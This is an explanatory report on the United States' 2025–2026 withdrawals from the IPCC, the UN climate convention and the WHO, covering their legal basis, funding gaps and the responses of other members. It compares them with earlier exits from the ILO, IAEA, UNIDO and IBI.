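The United States stopped taking part in the IPCC almost a year before it announced an exit. The administration reportedly refused to let US officials attend the session that opened in Hangzhou, China, on 24 February 2025, a difficult meeting that ran more than 30 hours over, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) records. It was the first session the United States had missed since 1988. NASA, the US space agency, also ended its contract for the technical staff of the working group on cutting emissions and abolished the post of NASA chief scientist, held by the group's co-chair, Kate Calvin. The United States also missed the next session, in Lima that October.

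The formal decision to leave came from a separate review. On 4 February 2025 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14199, which called for a review of every international organization and treaty to which the United States belonged. The State Department was to find those "contrary to the interests of the United States", as Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* explains, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio was to recommend which ones to leave. The review led to a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that listed 66 bodies to leave.

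The State Department gave the same reasons for every organization on the list, calling them "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful" and a threat to American sovereignty. *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reports that the list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and that further reviews were under way.

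For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". Trump needed a definition like this because many of the listed UN bodies have no members of their own. The UN Population Fund, for example, is part of the UN, so a state cannot resign from it while staying in the UN. Other listed bodies received no US money that could be stopped. One was UN-REDD, a forest programme, according to Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*.

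The number 66 overstates how many memberships the United States gave up. The country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of these on the list. They suggest that the State Department and other agencies may have resisted a longer list.

The IPCC has no membership treaty either, so the United States did not have to give notice before leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so the United States is still eligible. A government can leave the IPCC only by no longer sending delegates, nominating authors and giving money, and the United States had done all of this in 2025. The memorandum therefore changed very little in practice, and a later administration could undo it by sending a delegation to the next session. An American, Ko Barrett, was running the panel's secretariat as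 interim secretary in October 2026.

### Leaving the climate convention

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty with 198 parties. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which builds on it, countries set their own plans for cutting emissions. Parties to the UNFCCC owe dues to the secretariat's core budget, and the American share is about 22%. Article 25 of the UNFCCC lets a party leave one year after giving written notice.

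The United States gave formal notice under Article 25 of the convention on 27 February 2026. Before that, it was unclear whether it would use Article 25, since under the memorandum's definition it could have "withdrawn" by staying away and not paying. The official notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), sets the departure for 27 February 2027. No country had left the convention before.

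The US share of the climate secretariat's €74.1 million core budget for 2024–2025 was about €8 million a year. In January 2025, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of UN climate envoy Michael Bloomberg, promised that it and other American donors would cover US dues and reporting duties, according to Argus Media's *US exits UN climate change bodies, climate fund* (2026). The UNFCCC says the budget was fully funded by the end of 2025.

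The convention's trust fund for projects, which depends on voluntary contributions, was much worse off. It had received €130.2 million of the €215.6 million budgeted for 2024 and 2025, and some projects had received nothing.

Private donors have since become major contributors to this second fund. According to the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026), it received $37 million in the first eight months of 2026, including $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which gave more than any government. Four private foundations together gave half of the money. Bloomberg's gift was larger than a year of American dues, but the secretariat lists it as project money, so it does not show who was paying the American share of the core budget in 2026.

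Foundations can cover the US share of the secretariat's running costs because it is small, but they could hardly replace American climate aid. The Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries. That is several hundred times the yearly US dues to the secretariat. The administration also gave up the US seat on the fund's board the day after the memorandum.

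### Leaving and returning without the Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who may end one. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992 without opposition. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, still calls it an open question whether a president acting alone can leave a treaty the Senate has approved.

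Most lawyers think the president can withdraw the US from the climate convention. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, write in Just Security that the mainstream view allows a president to withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. Presidents have often withdrawn from treaties this way since 1979. Congress could try to stop them by statute, as it did for NATO in a 2024 defence law, but Biniaz thinks it unlikely to do so for the climate convention and expects such a law would be open to challenge.

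Lawyers disagree more about how the United States could come back. A state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it deposits its papers, and the United States could then rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing a second set. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still holds, so a future president could rejoin the convention without another vote. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School finds the case "very strong" and points out that presidents took the United States back into the International Labour Organization and UNESCO on their own authority. But Gerrard notes that no court has tested the argument for the climate convention. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes there is "no way back" because the Senate would have to vote again.

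The American lawyers are probably right, since Depledge's expertise is in the negotiations rather than in US constitutional law. Still, a president who relied on the 1992 vote would risk a lawsuit, and if Depledge is right, 34 senators could keep the United States out of both the convention and the Paris Agreement. A president could return to the IPCC without either risk.

### Losses that other donors cannot cover

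Private money cannot replace data that the government stops collecting. In 2025 the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, failed to submit the emissions report that the convention requires. Bloomberg has promised to fund American reporting, which can pay people to estimate the missing figures. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get "pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide from energy. But they depend on detailed statistics from the US Energy Information Administration, which is not guaranteed to keep publishing them. Emissions from farming and land use, and of other greenhouse gases, are much harder to estimate.

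The IPCC lost the American staff of a technical support unit, which gives a working group scientific and operational help, just as governments were settling the outlines of the new reports. The loss does not appear in the trust fund's accounts because NASA supplied the staff directly.

American authors were easier to keep. The US government nominated none for the current round, but American scientists joined through other channels. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with US affiliations, about 8% of the 664 experts mentioned in the IPCC's (2026) draft record of its Lima session. A group of American universities and research institutions is raising money for their travel, with help from several philanthropies. Gabi Hegerl of the University of Edinburgh, who has worked on several IPCC reports, says US scientists are nonetheless contributing less for now.

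Donors can't replace a government's approval of a report. A government that has agreed to the wording can't easily dispute the findings later. As things stand, the United States will have no say over the wording of the next reports and will be free to ignore them.

Some climate advocates see this as a gain. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the Trump administration would only have obstructed the UN climate talks. Events at the International Maritime Organization, which the United States is not leaving, provide some evidence for his view. In 2025 the United States threatened countries and negotiators there with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions, and the members postponed the plan. Biniaz replies that American negotiators used to broker compromises, so the remaining countries may find it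 harder to agree without them.

### The fund and the reports in December 2026

The IPCC's members disagree mainly about when to publish the three main reports of the seventh round. The United States did not cause this dispute, which began in 2024, when US delegates were still attending. The countries in the Paris Agreement will hold their second "global stocktake", a review of progress, in 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out by then, while India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

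The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). All four put the first report in April or May 2028. Two would finish in autumn 2028, one in February 2029 and one in July 2029. India and Saudi Arabia argue that a compressed schedule would shut out developing countries, whose governments have fewer people to review drafts. India also points out that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, too early for most of the reports even on a compressed schedule. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

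The shortage of money strengthens the argument about participation, because the trust fund mainly pays for developing countries to attend. In March 2026 the secretariat calculated how long its cash would last at three levels of spending.

| Spending plan | If gifts stay at CHF 3.8 million a year | Yearly gifts needed to finish the reports and keep CHF 5 million for closing down |
|---|---|---|
| As budgeted, all meetings in person | Cash runs out by the end of 2028 | CHF 5.8 million |
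| Many meetings online, less translation | CHF 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 | CHF 4.1 million |
| All meetings online, no translation or printing | CHF 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 | CHF 1.9 million |

To complete the reports as planned, the panel needs about CHF 2 million a year more than it received in 2025. That is a small sum for any large government, and close to what the United States used to give on average. But by the middle of 2026 the panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to a statement by its deputy secretary that the Pacific news service PINA reported. The cheapest plan would solve the cash problem by holding every meeting online and leaving the reports untranslated, which would serve delegates from poorer countries worst.

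In the spring the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said he had no "existential angst" about money and expected to have enough to finish the reports except in the worst cases. By October the panel was in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session. Its members had failed to agree on a timetable or approve a budget for 2027. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the timetable (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026).

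The immediate danger in the autumn was therefore that the IPCC would lack permission to spend, rather than cash. The secretariat's March figures implied that the IPCC would end 2026 with nearly CHF 10 million even if donations did not rise above their 2025 level. But the IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments could have stopped its work while it still had money.

The panel's members approved a 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026, at the end of an online session, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel announced that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions". Carbon Brief also heard that the decision covers work only until the next session,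 in Singapore in March 2027, when governments will return to the timetable after six failed attempts to settle it.

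## The US exit from the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) sets international health standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to epidemics. The United States used to give it about $680 million a year, dozens of times what it gave the IPCC and the climate secretariat together. The US stopped paying in January 2025 and declared a year later that it had left, with two years of assessed contributions unpaid.

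### Two attempts to leave

President Trump first tried to withdraw the United States from the WHO during the COVID-19 pandemic. He suspended American funding in April 2020 and gave notice of withdrawal in July. President Biden retracted the notice in January 2021, before the required one-year notice period had ended, according to Think Global Health, a Council on Foreign Relations website.

Trump tried again to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, with an executive order that dealt only with that organization. (Order 14199, which led to the 66 later exits, came two weeks afterwards.) The United States gave formal notice on 22 January, and the United Nations recorded that the exit would take effect a year later.

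The United States stopped paying at once instead of at the end of its notice year. According to the US health department, HHS, the United States also recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices that year, left the WHO's committees and working groups, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. In May 2025 the American seat at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, was empty for the first time. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. sent a video inviting other governments to join the United States in creating "new institutions", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*.

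The US government declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government blamed the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. The government said the WHO had been slow to declare an emergency and had praised China despite evidence that China was under-reporting cases. The WHO replied that it had acted quickly and shared all the information it had.

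### The condition Congress set in 1948

The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. Its drafters left one out because they thought the fight against disease needed every country. Congress was uneasy about joining on those terms, so the joint resolution that authorized American membership in June 1948 reserved a right to leave "on a one-year notice". It also required that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year", a condition that is still in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. President Truman accepted membership subject to these terms. The World Health Assembly approved them unanimously, and the United States remains the only member with such a right to leave.

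The United States gave the notice but did not pay. The State Department said that the WHO's failures had already cost American taxpayers and the economy too much. On the day of the exit, the government added that the 1948 terms do not require payment. Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) points out that this contradicts the text of the terms.

In a report that January, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked the members whether the "current fiscal year" is the year of the notice or the year of the exit, and whether payment is a condition of leaving or just a debt that the United States must settle. If payment is a condition, the United States is still a member; otherwise, it has left but still owes the money. Treating payment as a debt is the best legal defence of the exit, but it doesn't excuse the refusal to pay.

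Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that payment is a condition of withdrawal. It quotes the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who said in 1947 that the United States should pay for the year in which it left "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements". The argument seems right, because a promise to pay would not have protected the organization's finances if the United States could leave without keeping it.

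It is harder to say which year's dues the United States must pay. An early draft of the resolution required only 90 days' notice, so the notice and the exit would usually have fallen in the same year. This may be why nobody in Congress specified the year. The United States would owe about $130 million if only the 2025 dues count, and about $156 million if only the 2026 dues count. According to Just Security, it must pay at least everything due through 2025.

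The exit's legality under American law is also in doubt. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, argues that Congress must approve the exit because it approved the entry, Fortune (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, written about the 2020 attempt, found it unclear whether the president could decide alone. But Gostin concedes that nothing is likely to stop the president, since nobody has sued and Congress has not objected. Schaefer compares the WHO to a boyfriend who says his girlfriend can't break up with him because she still has his promise ring. The comparison describes the WHO's practical position well, though it is a weak reading of the 1948 text.

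### What the members decided

The WHO's 34-member Executive Board met in February 2026 and was expected to advise the Assembly on the American exit. Israel was the only member to speak about it, saying that the exit had taken effect and there was nothing to discuss. The Board took no position. China, which is not on the Board, said it was astonished that so many members had kept silent, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

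In May the Assembly dealt with the exit indirectly, by agreeing to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million is still unpaid by then. The rule it applied is much like the UN's Article 19. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that the committee in charge approved the suspension by consensus and without debate, as part of a list that also included Nigeria, Panama and seven other developing countries.

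The decision to suspend the American vote implies that the United States has not left, because only members have votes. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called the decision "consequential" for that reason. But the members never voted on the exit, and the WHO still describes the American notice as pending.

The suspension will hardly sway the present government, but not recognizing the exit could make it easier for a later one to return. In 1949 and 1950, the Soviet Union and its allies announced that they were leaving the WHO. The WHO called them "inactive" members, and almost all the communist countries had returned by 1956, after paying 5% of the dues they had missed. On those terms, the United States could settle its $280 million debt for $14 million, plus 5% of whatever the WHO bills it from 2026 on.

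Think Global Health argues that this approach could also spare a future president from needing two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin. It is doubtful that rejoining would require that vote, because the United States joined through a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. But a president who could simply resume attending would not need even that majority. The drawback is that other governments can see how minor the consequences might be if they stopped paying for several years and then returned.

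### Three figures for one debt

News reports and legal commentary give three different figures for the American debt.

| Reported debt | Source | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| $133 million | Just Security | About half the dues for 2024 and 2025, plus $3 million from 2023 |
| $260.6 million | Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* | The full dues for 2024 and 2025, at $130.3 million a year |
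| $278 million | Michigan Public | The same two years, probably at a later exchange rate and with the 2023 remainder |

The WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. Just Security counts $65 million for each year, half of the full bill, so it probably left out the part in francs. Its figure for 2026, $77 million, is also about half of the $155.6 million reported elsewhere.

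The franc gained more than 10% against the dollar during 2025, which would raise the dollar value of the half owed in francs by about $15 million. Adding that and the $3 million from 2023 to $260.6 million gives about $278 million. This is a reconstruction, but it fits all three figures, so $278 million is the best estimate of the debt at the time of the exit.

Half of the debt dates from before the decision to leave. The Biden administration, which usually paid late, had not yet paid the 2024 dues when it left office, so the WHO lost two years of dues instead of one.

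### Why the damage was uneven

According to HHS, the United States paid the WHO an average of about $111 million a year in assessed contributions and $570 million in voluntary ones. The voluntary part, five-sixths of the total, had always varied widely. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025) lists $105 million for fiscal year 2020 and $694 million for fiscal year 2022.

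The WHO lost both assessed dues and voluntary contributions from the United States within weeks. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) shows that the organization wrote off the American dues for both years, which cut its expected assessed contributions from $1,148 million to $887 million. The United States also ended agreements for voluntary contributions with $259 million still unspent. Of that, $125.4 million was for the WHO's regular programmes, $100 million for emergency operations and $32.6 million for polio eradication. In all, the WHO lost about $520 million with less than a year of its two-year budget left.

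Most voluntary contributions to the WHO are earmarked, as at UNESCO, and the WHO relies on assessed contributions and other flexible money to pay its staff. When a donor stops giving, the programme it supported loses that money, and the WHO cannot replace it with funds that another donor has earmarked for something else.

By the end of March 2025, the WHO had found or expected 96% of the money for its base budget, which covers its regular programmes but not polio or emergency operations. It was still $317 million short for salaries that year because most of the money was earmarked. The next table shows how unevenly the money was spread.

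| Part of the base budget | Share funded, including expected gifts |
|---|---|
| Health coverage, including most disease programmes | 108% |
| Management and support to countries | 86% |
| Healthier living conditions | 77% |
| Preparing for and responding to health emergencies | 62% |

The Geneva headquarters had 120% of its approved budget, yet it accounted for half of the shortfall in salary funding. The office for Africa had only 69% of its budget.

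This imbalance existed before the American exit. In September 2024, funding for the emergencies work was even lower, at 52%. But the WHO used its flexible money to fill such gaps, and the exit removed nearly a quarter of the assessed contributions that made up part of that money.

### A smaller organization

The WHO first looked for quick savings. It expected to save $148 million in 2025, including $70 million on travel and $36 million by not replacing staff who retired.

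In May 2025 the members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% less than the $5.3 billion originally planned and about 15% less than the 2024–2025 base budget of $4.97 billion. The total budget, which includes polio and emergencies, fell by 9%, from $6.8 billion to $6.2 billion.

The WHO's structural cuts went deeper. Its headquarters merged 76 departments into 34, and Tedros said that the WHO had halved its senior management. The organization had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them, or 25%, through layoffs and voluntary departures, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk that cites internal documents obtained by Reuters. KFF counts almost 3,000 lost positions, or 22%, so it must be using a broader definition of the workforce.

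Funding remained uneven after the WHO cut its budget. In February 2026 the organization still lacked 15% of the reduced amount, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. The shortages were worst in emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections, health financing and climate. Preparedness and protecting people from medical costs were already among the worst-funded areas a year earlier. A budget cut leaves donors' earmarks in place, so the programmes donors favour keep their money while the others compete for less.

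These gaps worried members when the Assembly met in May 2026, during a new Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Health Policy Watch reported that delegates warned that staff cuts and a large shortfall in emergency funding were putting the WHO's operations at risk.

The United States also began to use its influence over other organizations' money. In July 2026 it released $600 million for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and cut the WHO off from Gavi's funding, according to *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported that by September the United States had proposed ending its funding of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). PAHO is a separate organization that also serves as the WHO's office for the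 Americas.

### What the other members paid

The remaining members did not take over the American share. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) explains the "78% model" that the organization's secretariat proposed. Every member's dues are calculated as if the United States were still paying 22% of the total, so the exit doesn't raise anyone else's dues, and the WHO plans to spend only the other 78%.

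The members raised all assessed contributions (dues) by 20% in May 2025. They had planned this increase in 2022, before the US exit, as a step towards having dues cover half of the base budget by 2030–2031, but the exit probably made it harder to refuse. The increase brings in about $90 million a year from the remaining members. That covers about two-thirds of the American dues for 2025, leaving nothing to replace American voluntary contributions.

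The other members now owe about $537 million a year, roughly a quarter of the new base budget. (Health Policy Watch put the share at 40%, but the bills do not add up to that.)

At its average rate, the United States would have given the WHO nearly $1.4 billion over two years. The WHO cut $1.1 billion from its planned base budget, and the increase in dues brings in about $180 million over the same period. The WHO therefore seems to have adjusted to the exit mainly by doing less, though the comparison is rough because some American gifts went to polio and emergencies, which have separate budgets.

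### China as a replacement

The United States does not pay its assessed contributions, and China is now the largest payer. China's dues rose from $87.6 million in 2025 to $137.8 million in 2026, more than the United States had owed in 2025. About $27 million of the increase came from the UN's new scale of assessments, which raised China's share from 15% to 20% because its economy had grown. The other $23 million came from a 20% increase in all members' dues. China was one of only two countries to speak against that increase at the Executive Board in February 2025, citing a "sluggish" world economy, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

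In May 2025 Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong told the Assembly that China would give the WHO another $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, 林 found no public record of any payment. The WHO's list of pledges gave specific amounts for Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar but marked China's as to be confirmed. Another Taiwanese report, 自由時報's *一毛未付？美退出WHO 北京喊捐159億兌現多少竟成謎* (2026), also called the amount paid a mystery. Taiwanese media have reason to be sceptical because Beijing keeps Taiwan out of the WHO, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also reported that China's voluntary contributions had stayed low in 2025.

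China's mission in Geneva said only that the $500 million included assessed contributions as well as support for projects, so part of the pledge is money China has to pay anyway. At the 2026 rate, China will owe about $689 million in dues over five years. If all its dues count, it could keep its promise without giving anything extra. If only the increase over its 2025 bill counts, that would cover about $250 million, half of the pledge.

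Even if all $500 million were new money, it would come to $100 million a year, about 15% of what the United States used to give. China may gain influence without spending that much. It has nominated Song Li, a public health official, to succeed Tedros as Director-General in the election due in May 2027.

### Argentina follows

Argentina gave notice in March 2025 and declared its exit complete a year later. Its departure hardly affects the budget, since it would have owed only about $3.4 million for 2026. Legally, it was more awkward for the WHO than the American exit because Argentina had not reserved a right to leave. Argentina relied instead on the Vienna Convention's rules for treaties without an exit clause, but Tedros's report advised the members not to accept this.

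In February 2026, the WHO's Executive Board sent the World Health Assembly a draft, submitted by Argentina and Israel, that would have accepted Argentina's withdrawal. In May, Paraguay asked the Assembly to recognize the withdrawal formally, which would have shown every other member how to leave. A group led by Norway wanted to keep the matter vague. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes the compromise, in which the Assembly took note of Argentina's notice and decided that no further action was "desirable" for the time being.

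Argentina stayed in PAHO, which combines vaccine orders from countries in the Americas to get lower prices. After passengers on a cruise ship from an Argentine port fell ill with hantavirus in early 2026, this partial membership made it unclear whether Argentina had to report the outbreak to PAHO or to the WHO, according to Think Global Health.

### Whether the exit made a pandemic agreement easier

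In May 2025, four months after the United States left the talks, the WHO's members adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. They had been negotiating it since 2021. In the vote, 124 countries were in favour and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The United States did not take part.

WHO members were able to reach agreement with the United States taking part, as they did in May 2024 when they approved revised rules on reporting outbreaks. The American exit may still have made the pandemic agreement easier to reach, as some climate advocates hope it will in the UN climate talks. The timing fits, and the Trump administration would probably not have supported the agreement, since it refuses to be bound by it or by the revised rules.

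The members also adopted the agreement without settling its hardest part, which is how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what access to vaccines and treatments they will get in return. They left this to a later annex, and the agreement cannot enter into force until they finish it, as Think Global Health explains. They had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026.

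That dispute was still holding up the agreement in October 2026, according to *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), a report by the World Socialist Web Site, a far-left outlet hostile to the US government. Countries that supply pathogen data want guaranteed access to the resulting products, while countries with large drug industries want to protect their patents. The American exit removed one party from the dispute but did not bring the others closer together. The United States is still a member of the UN, where it blocked a separate declaration on preparing for pandemics.

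## Four technical bodies that lost a main funder: the ILO, IAEA, UNIDO and IBI

Nearly every government has some use for a health or education agency. Agencies with narrower jobs have also lost their largest funders, and one of them closed.

| Body | Who stopped paying | Share of the budget | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | United States, which left in 1977 | 25% | Cut planned spending by about a fifth and raised gifts from 30 donors | The United States returned in 1980 |
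| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | United States, which suspended payment in 1982 | About a quarter | Gave an assurance about Israel's membership | The United States resumed in 1983 |
| UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | United States, which left in 1996 | About a quarter | Cut staff, restructured and got extra pledges from Denmark and Switzerland | Survived, but more Western members left from 2012 |
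| Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) | France, Spain and Italy, from 1984 | Nearly 90% | Found no other payer | Closed in 1988 |

### The ILO, 1975–1980

The ILO sets international labour standards and checks whether governments keep to them. Each member country sends two government delegates, one union delegate and one employer delegate to the ILO's yearly conference, and all four vote independently.

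Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States’ Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, dates the ILO's break with Washington to 1970, when a new Director-General made a Soviet citizen one of his assistants. George Meany, the anti-communist head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, protested that Moscow was gaining too much influence. Congress held back half of that year's contribution, about $3.8 million, though the United States later paid it. In 1974 the ILO's conference condemned Israel for racism and for violating union rights, without asking any expert body to examine the charges. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer.

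In November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger sent a letter giving the two years' notice that the ILO's constitution requires for a member to withdraw. He complained that governments controlled many of the union and employer delegates, and that the ILO judged some countries' human rights more harshly than others', condemned states without due process, and spent too much time on politics. Kissinger meant the letter as a warning. *International Labor Organization Statement by the President* (Carter, 1977) quotes his statement that the United States "does not desire to leave" and did not expect to.

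The ILO could do little about the first complaint. A 1954 inquiry had concluded that a strict test of independence might exclude the worker and employer delegates of a large proportion of member states, and the United States had accepted the situation for years. The complaints about politics and due process were easier to meet, because the members only had to vote differently.

In June 1977 the ILO's conference considered an American-inspired rule to screen out political resolutions that bypassed the organization's procedures. The vote was 134 in favour and 2 against, but 219 delegates abstained. Abstentions do not count towards the ILO's quorum, so the proposal failed. Delegates used the same tactic to defeat a report that listed violations of labour standards in the Soviet Union, Chile and several other countries.

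President Carter ended American membership in the ILO that November. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership*, Carter (1977) promised that the United States would return once the ILO was "again true to its proper principles and procedures". The Pope, Japan and the nine members of the European Community had all asked him to stay, as had his Secretary of State, who wanted to give the ILO another year.

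Beigbeder, who worked for a UN agency, thinks the United States left the ILO because of domestic politics. The WHO and UNESCO had passed similar resolutions against Israel, yet the United States was still a member of both. The ILO case differed because the AFL-CIO and the US Chamber of Commerce had each decided to withdraw their delegates, and Carter needed political support for an energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. This explanation is convincing for 1977, but it became less convincing six years later, when the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO too.

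The exit left the ILO $42.3 million short on a two-year budget of $169 million. The ILO cut its spending by $36.6 million and asked its members to give the remaining $5.7 million. By June 1978, thirty donors had given or promised about $6.7 million, including pledges of $1 million each from Iraq and Japan. The ILO abolished 110 posts, stopped publishing a well-regarded series of national labour laws, postponed meetings and reduced its regional services.

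The falling dollar was hurting the ILO at the same time. The ILO set its budget in dollars but had its headquarters in Geneva, and the dollar fell from 2.51 Swiss francs to 1.74. To keep the real value of its budget, the ILO needed another $22.5 million from its members, more than half of what it had lost when the United States left.

Moonman (1978), in *Death of the ILO*, reported from Geneva that delegations were demoralized and that the organization feared other countries would follow the United States out. There had been talk of a rival body under American leadership, but it never appeared. Israel stayed in the ILO because it feared that Arab states would block its return if it left. Western governments stayed too, probably because they thought they could change more from inside.

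That June the conference voted on another resolution condemning Israel, sponsored by Libya and Syria. This time most Western delegates abstained, as did delegates from several African and Latin American countries, including Zaire, Ivory Coast, Mexico and Venezuela. The resolution failed for lack of a quorum, the first such defeat in any UN agency for years. Beigbeder thinks the American exit helped, because some members had grown tired of these disputes, but warns that the change might not last.

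In February 1980 a cabinet-level committee that included union and business representatives told Carter that the ILO had moderated its political positions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US decides to rejoin world labor organization*. In *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, Carter (1980) repeated the complaints of 1975 as his reasons for having left. Many worker delegates still came from countries without free unions, but the voting in Geneva had changed. Just as importantly, so had the position of the American unions and employers whose withdrawal had made it hard for Carter to stay.

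The ILO never became less dependent on its largest contributor, the United States, which still pays 22% of its regular budget. GDN Online reported that the Trump administration had moved to cancel $107 million meant for the ILO as part of a $4.9 billion cut in foreign aid. ILO staff feared more job losses.

### The IAEA, 1982–1983

The IAEA inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad that was subject to those inspections. Arab governments wanted the agency to punish Israel, but suspending a member's rights takes a two-thirds majority. Rejecting a delegation's credentials, the papers that entitle delegates to take part in a meeting, takes only a simple majority. In September 1982 the General Conference narrowly rejected Israel's credentials.

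The American delegation walked out. The United States suspended its participation and payments while it reviewed whether to remain a member, but it did not give notice of withdrawal.

The vote had done Israel little practical harm. It came at the end of the yearly session, so the Israeli delegation lost its place at a meeting that was almost over, but Israel did not lose its membership. The Director-General, Hans Blix, could therefore assure the United States that Israel remained a full member with the right to take part in the agency's work, and the Americans came back in February 1983. The General Conference did not have to reverse its vote, which it could hardly have done before its next session in the autumn.

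Blix could satisfy Washington by accurately describing the legal position at the IAEA, but UNESCO officials did not have that option in 2011 because Palestine had become a member.

IAEA inspections continued during the five-month American walkout. The inspectors were the agency's own staff, and the walkout did not affect the agreements between the agency and individual countries that gave them the right to enter plants. A long suspension would have been more serious, because the United States paid about a quarter of the regular budget, which covered inspectors' salaries, and also supplied equipment and technical help. Five months was too short to test how well the agency could have managed without American support.

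The United States had strong reasons to keep the suspension short. An American law of 1978 made IAEA inspections a condition of most nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. Most countries had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build such weapons, and the treaty depended on IAEA inspections to check that they kept the promise. American inspectors could not have replaced the agency's, because many governments would have refused to let them in. That probably explains why the Reagan administration, which gave notice the following year that it would leave UNESCO, only suspended its participation in the IAEA.

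### UNIDO after 1996

UNIDO, also based in Vienna, helps developing countries build their industries. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, arguing that UNIDO was ineffective and duplicated other organizations' work. It left at the end of 1996, and UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget.

UNIDO cut its staff and reorganized. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, write that Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms, and that Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra voluntary contributions. The Director-General then tried and failed to bring the United States back.

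Much of this account comes from UNIDO's annual reports, and UNIDO had good reason to present the reforms as a success. But Britain stayed for another sixteen years, so the reforms seem to have had some effect.

In 2011 the British government reviewed the agencies it funded and judged UNIDO to be poor value for money, and Britain left at the end of 2012. New Zealand followed in 2013, France and Portugal in 2014, and Belgium in 2015. Even Denmark left in 2016, though it had been one of the two governments that offered extra money after the American exit.

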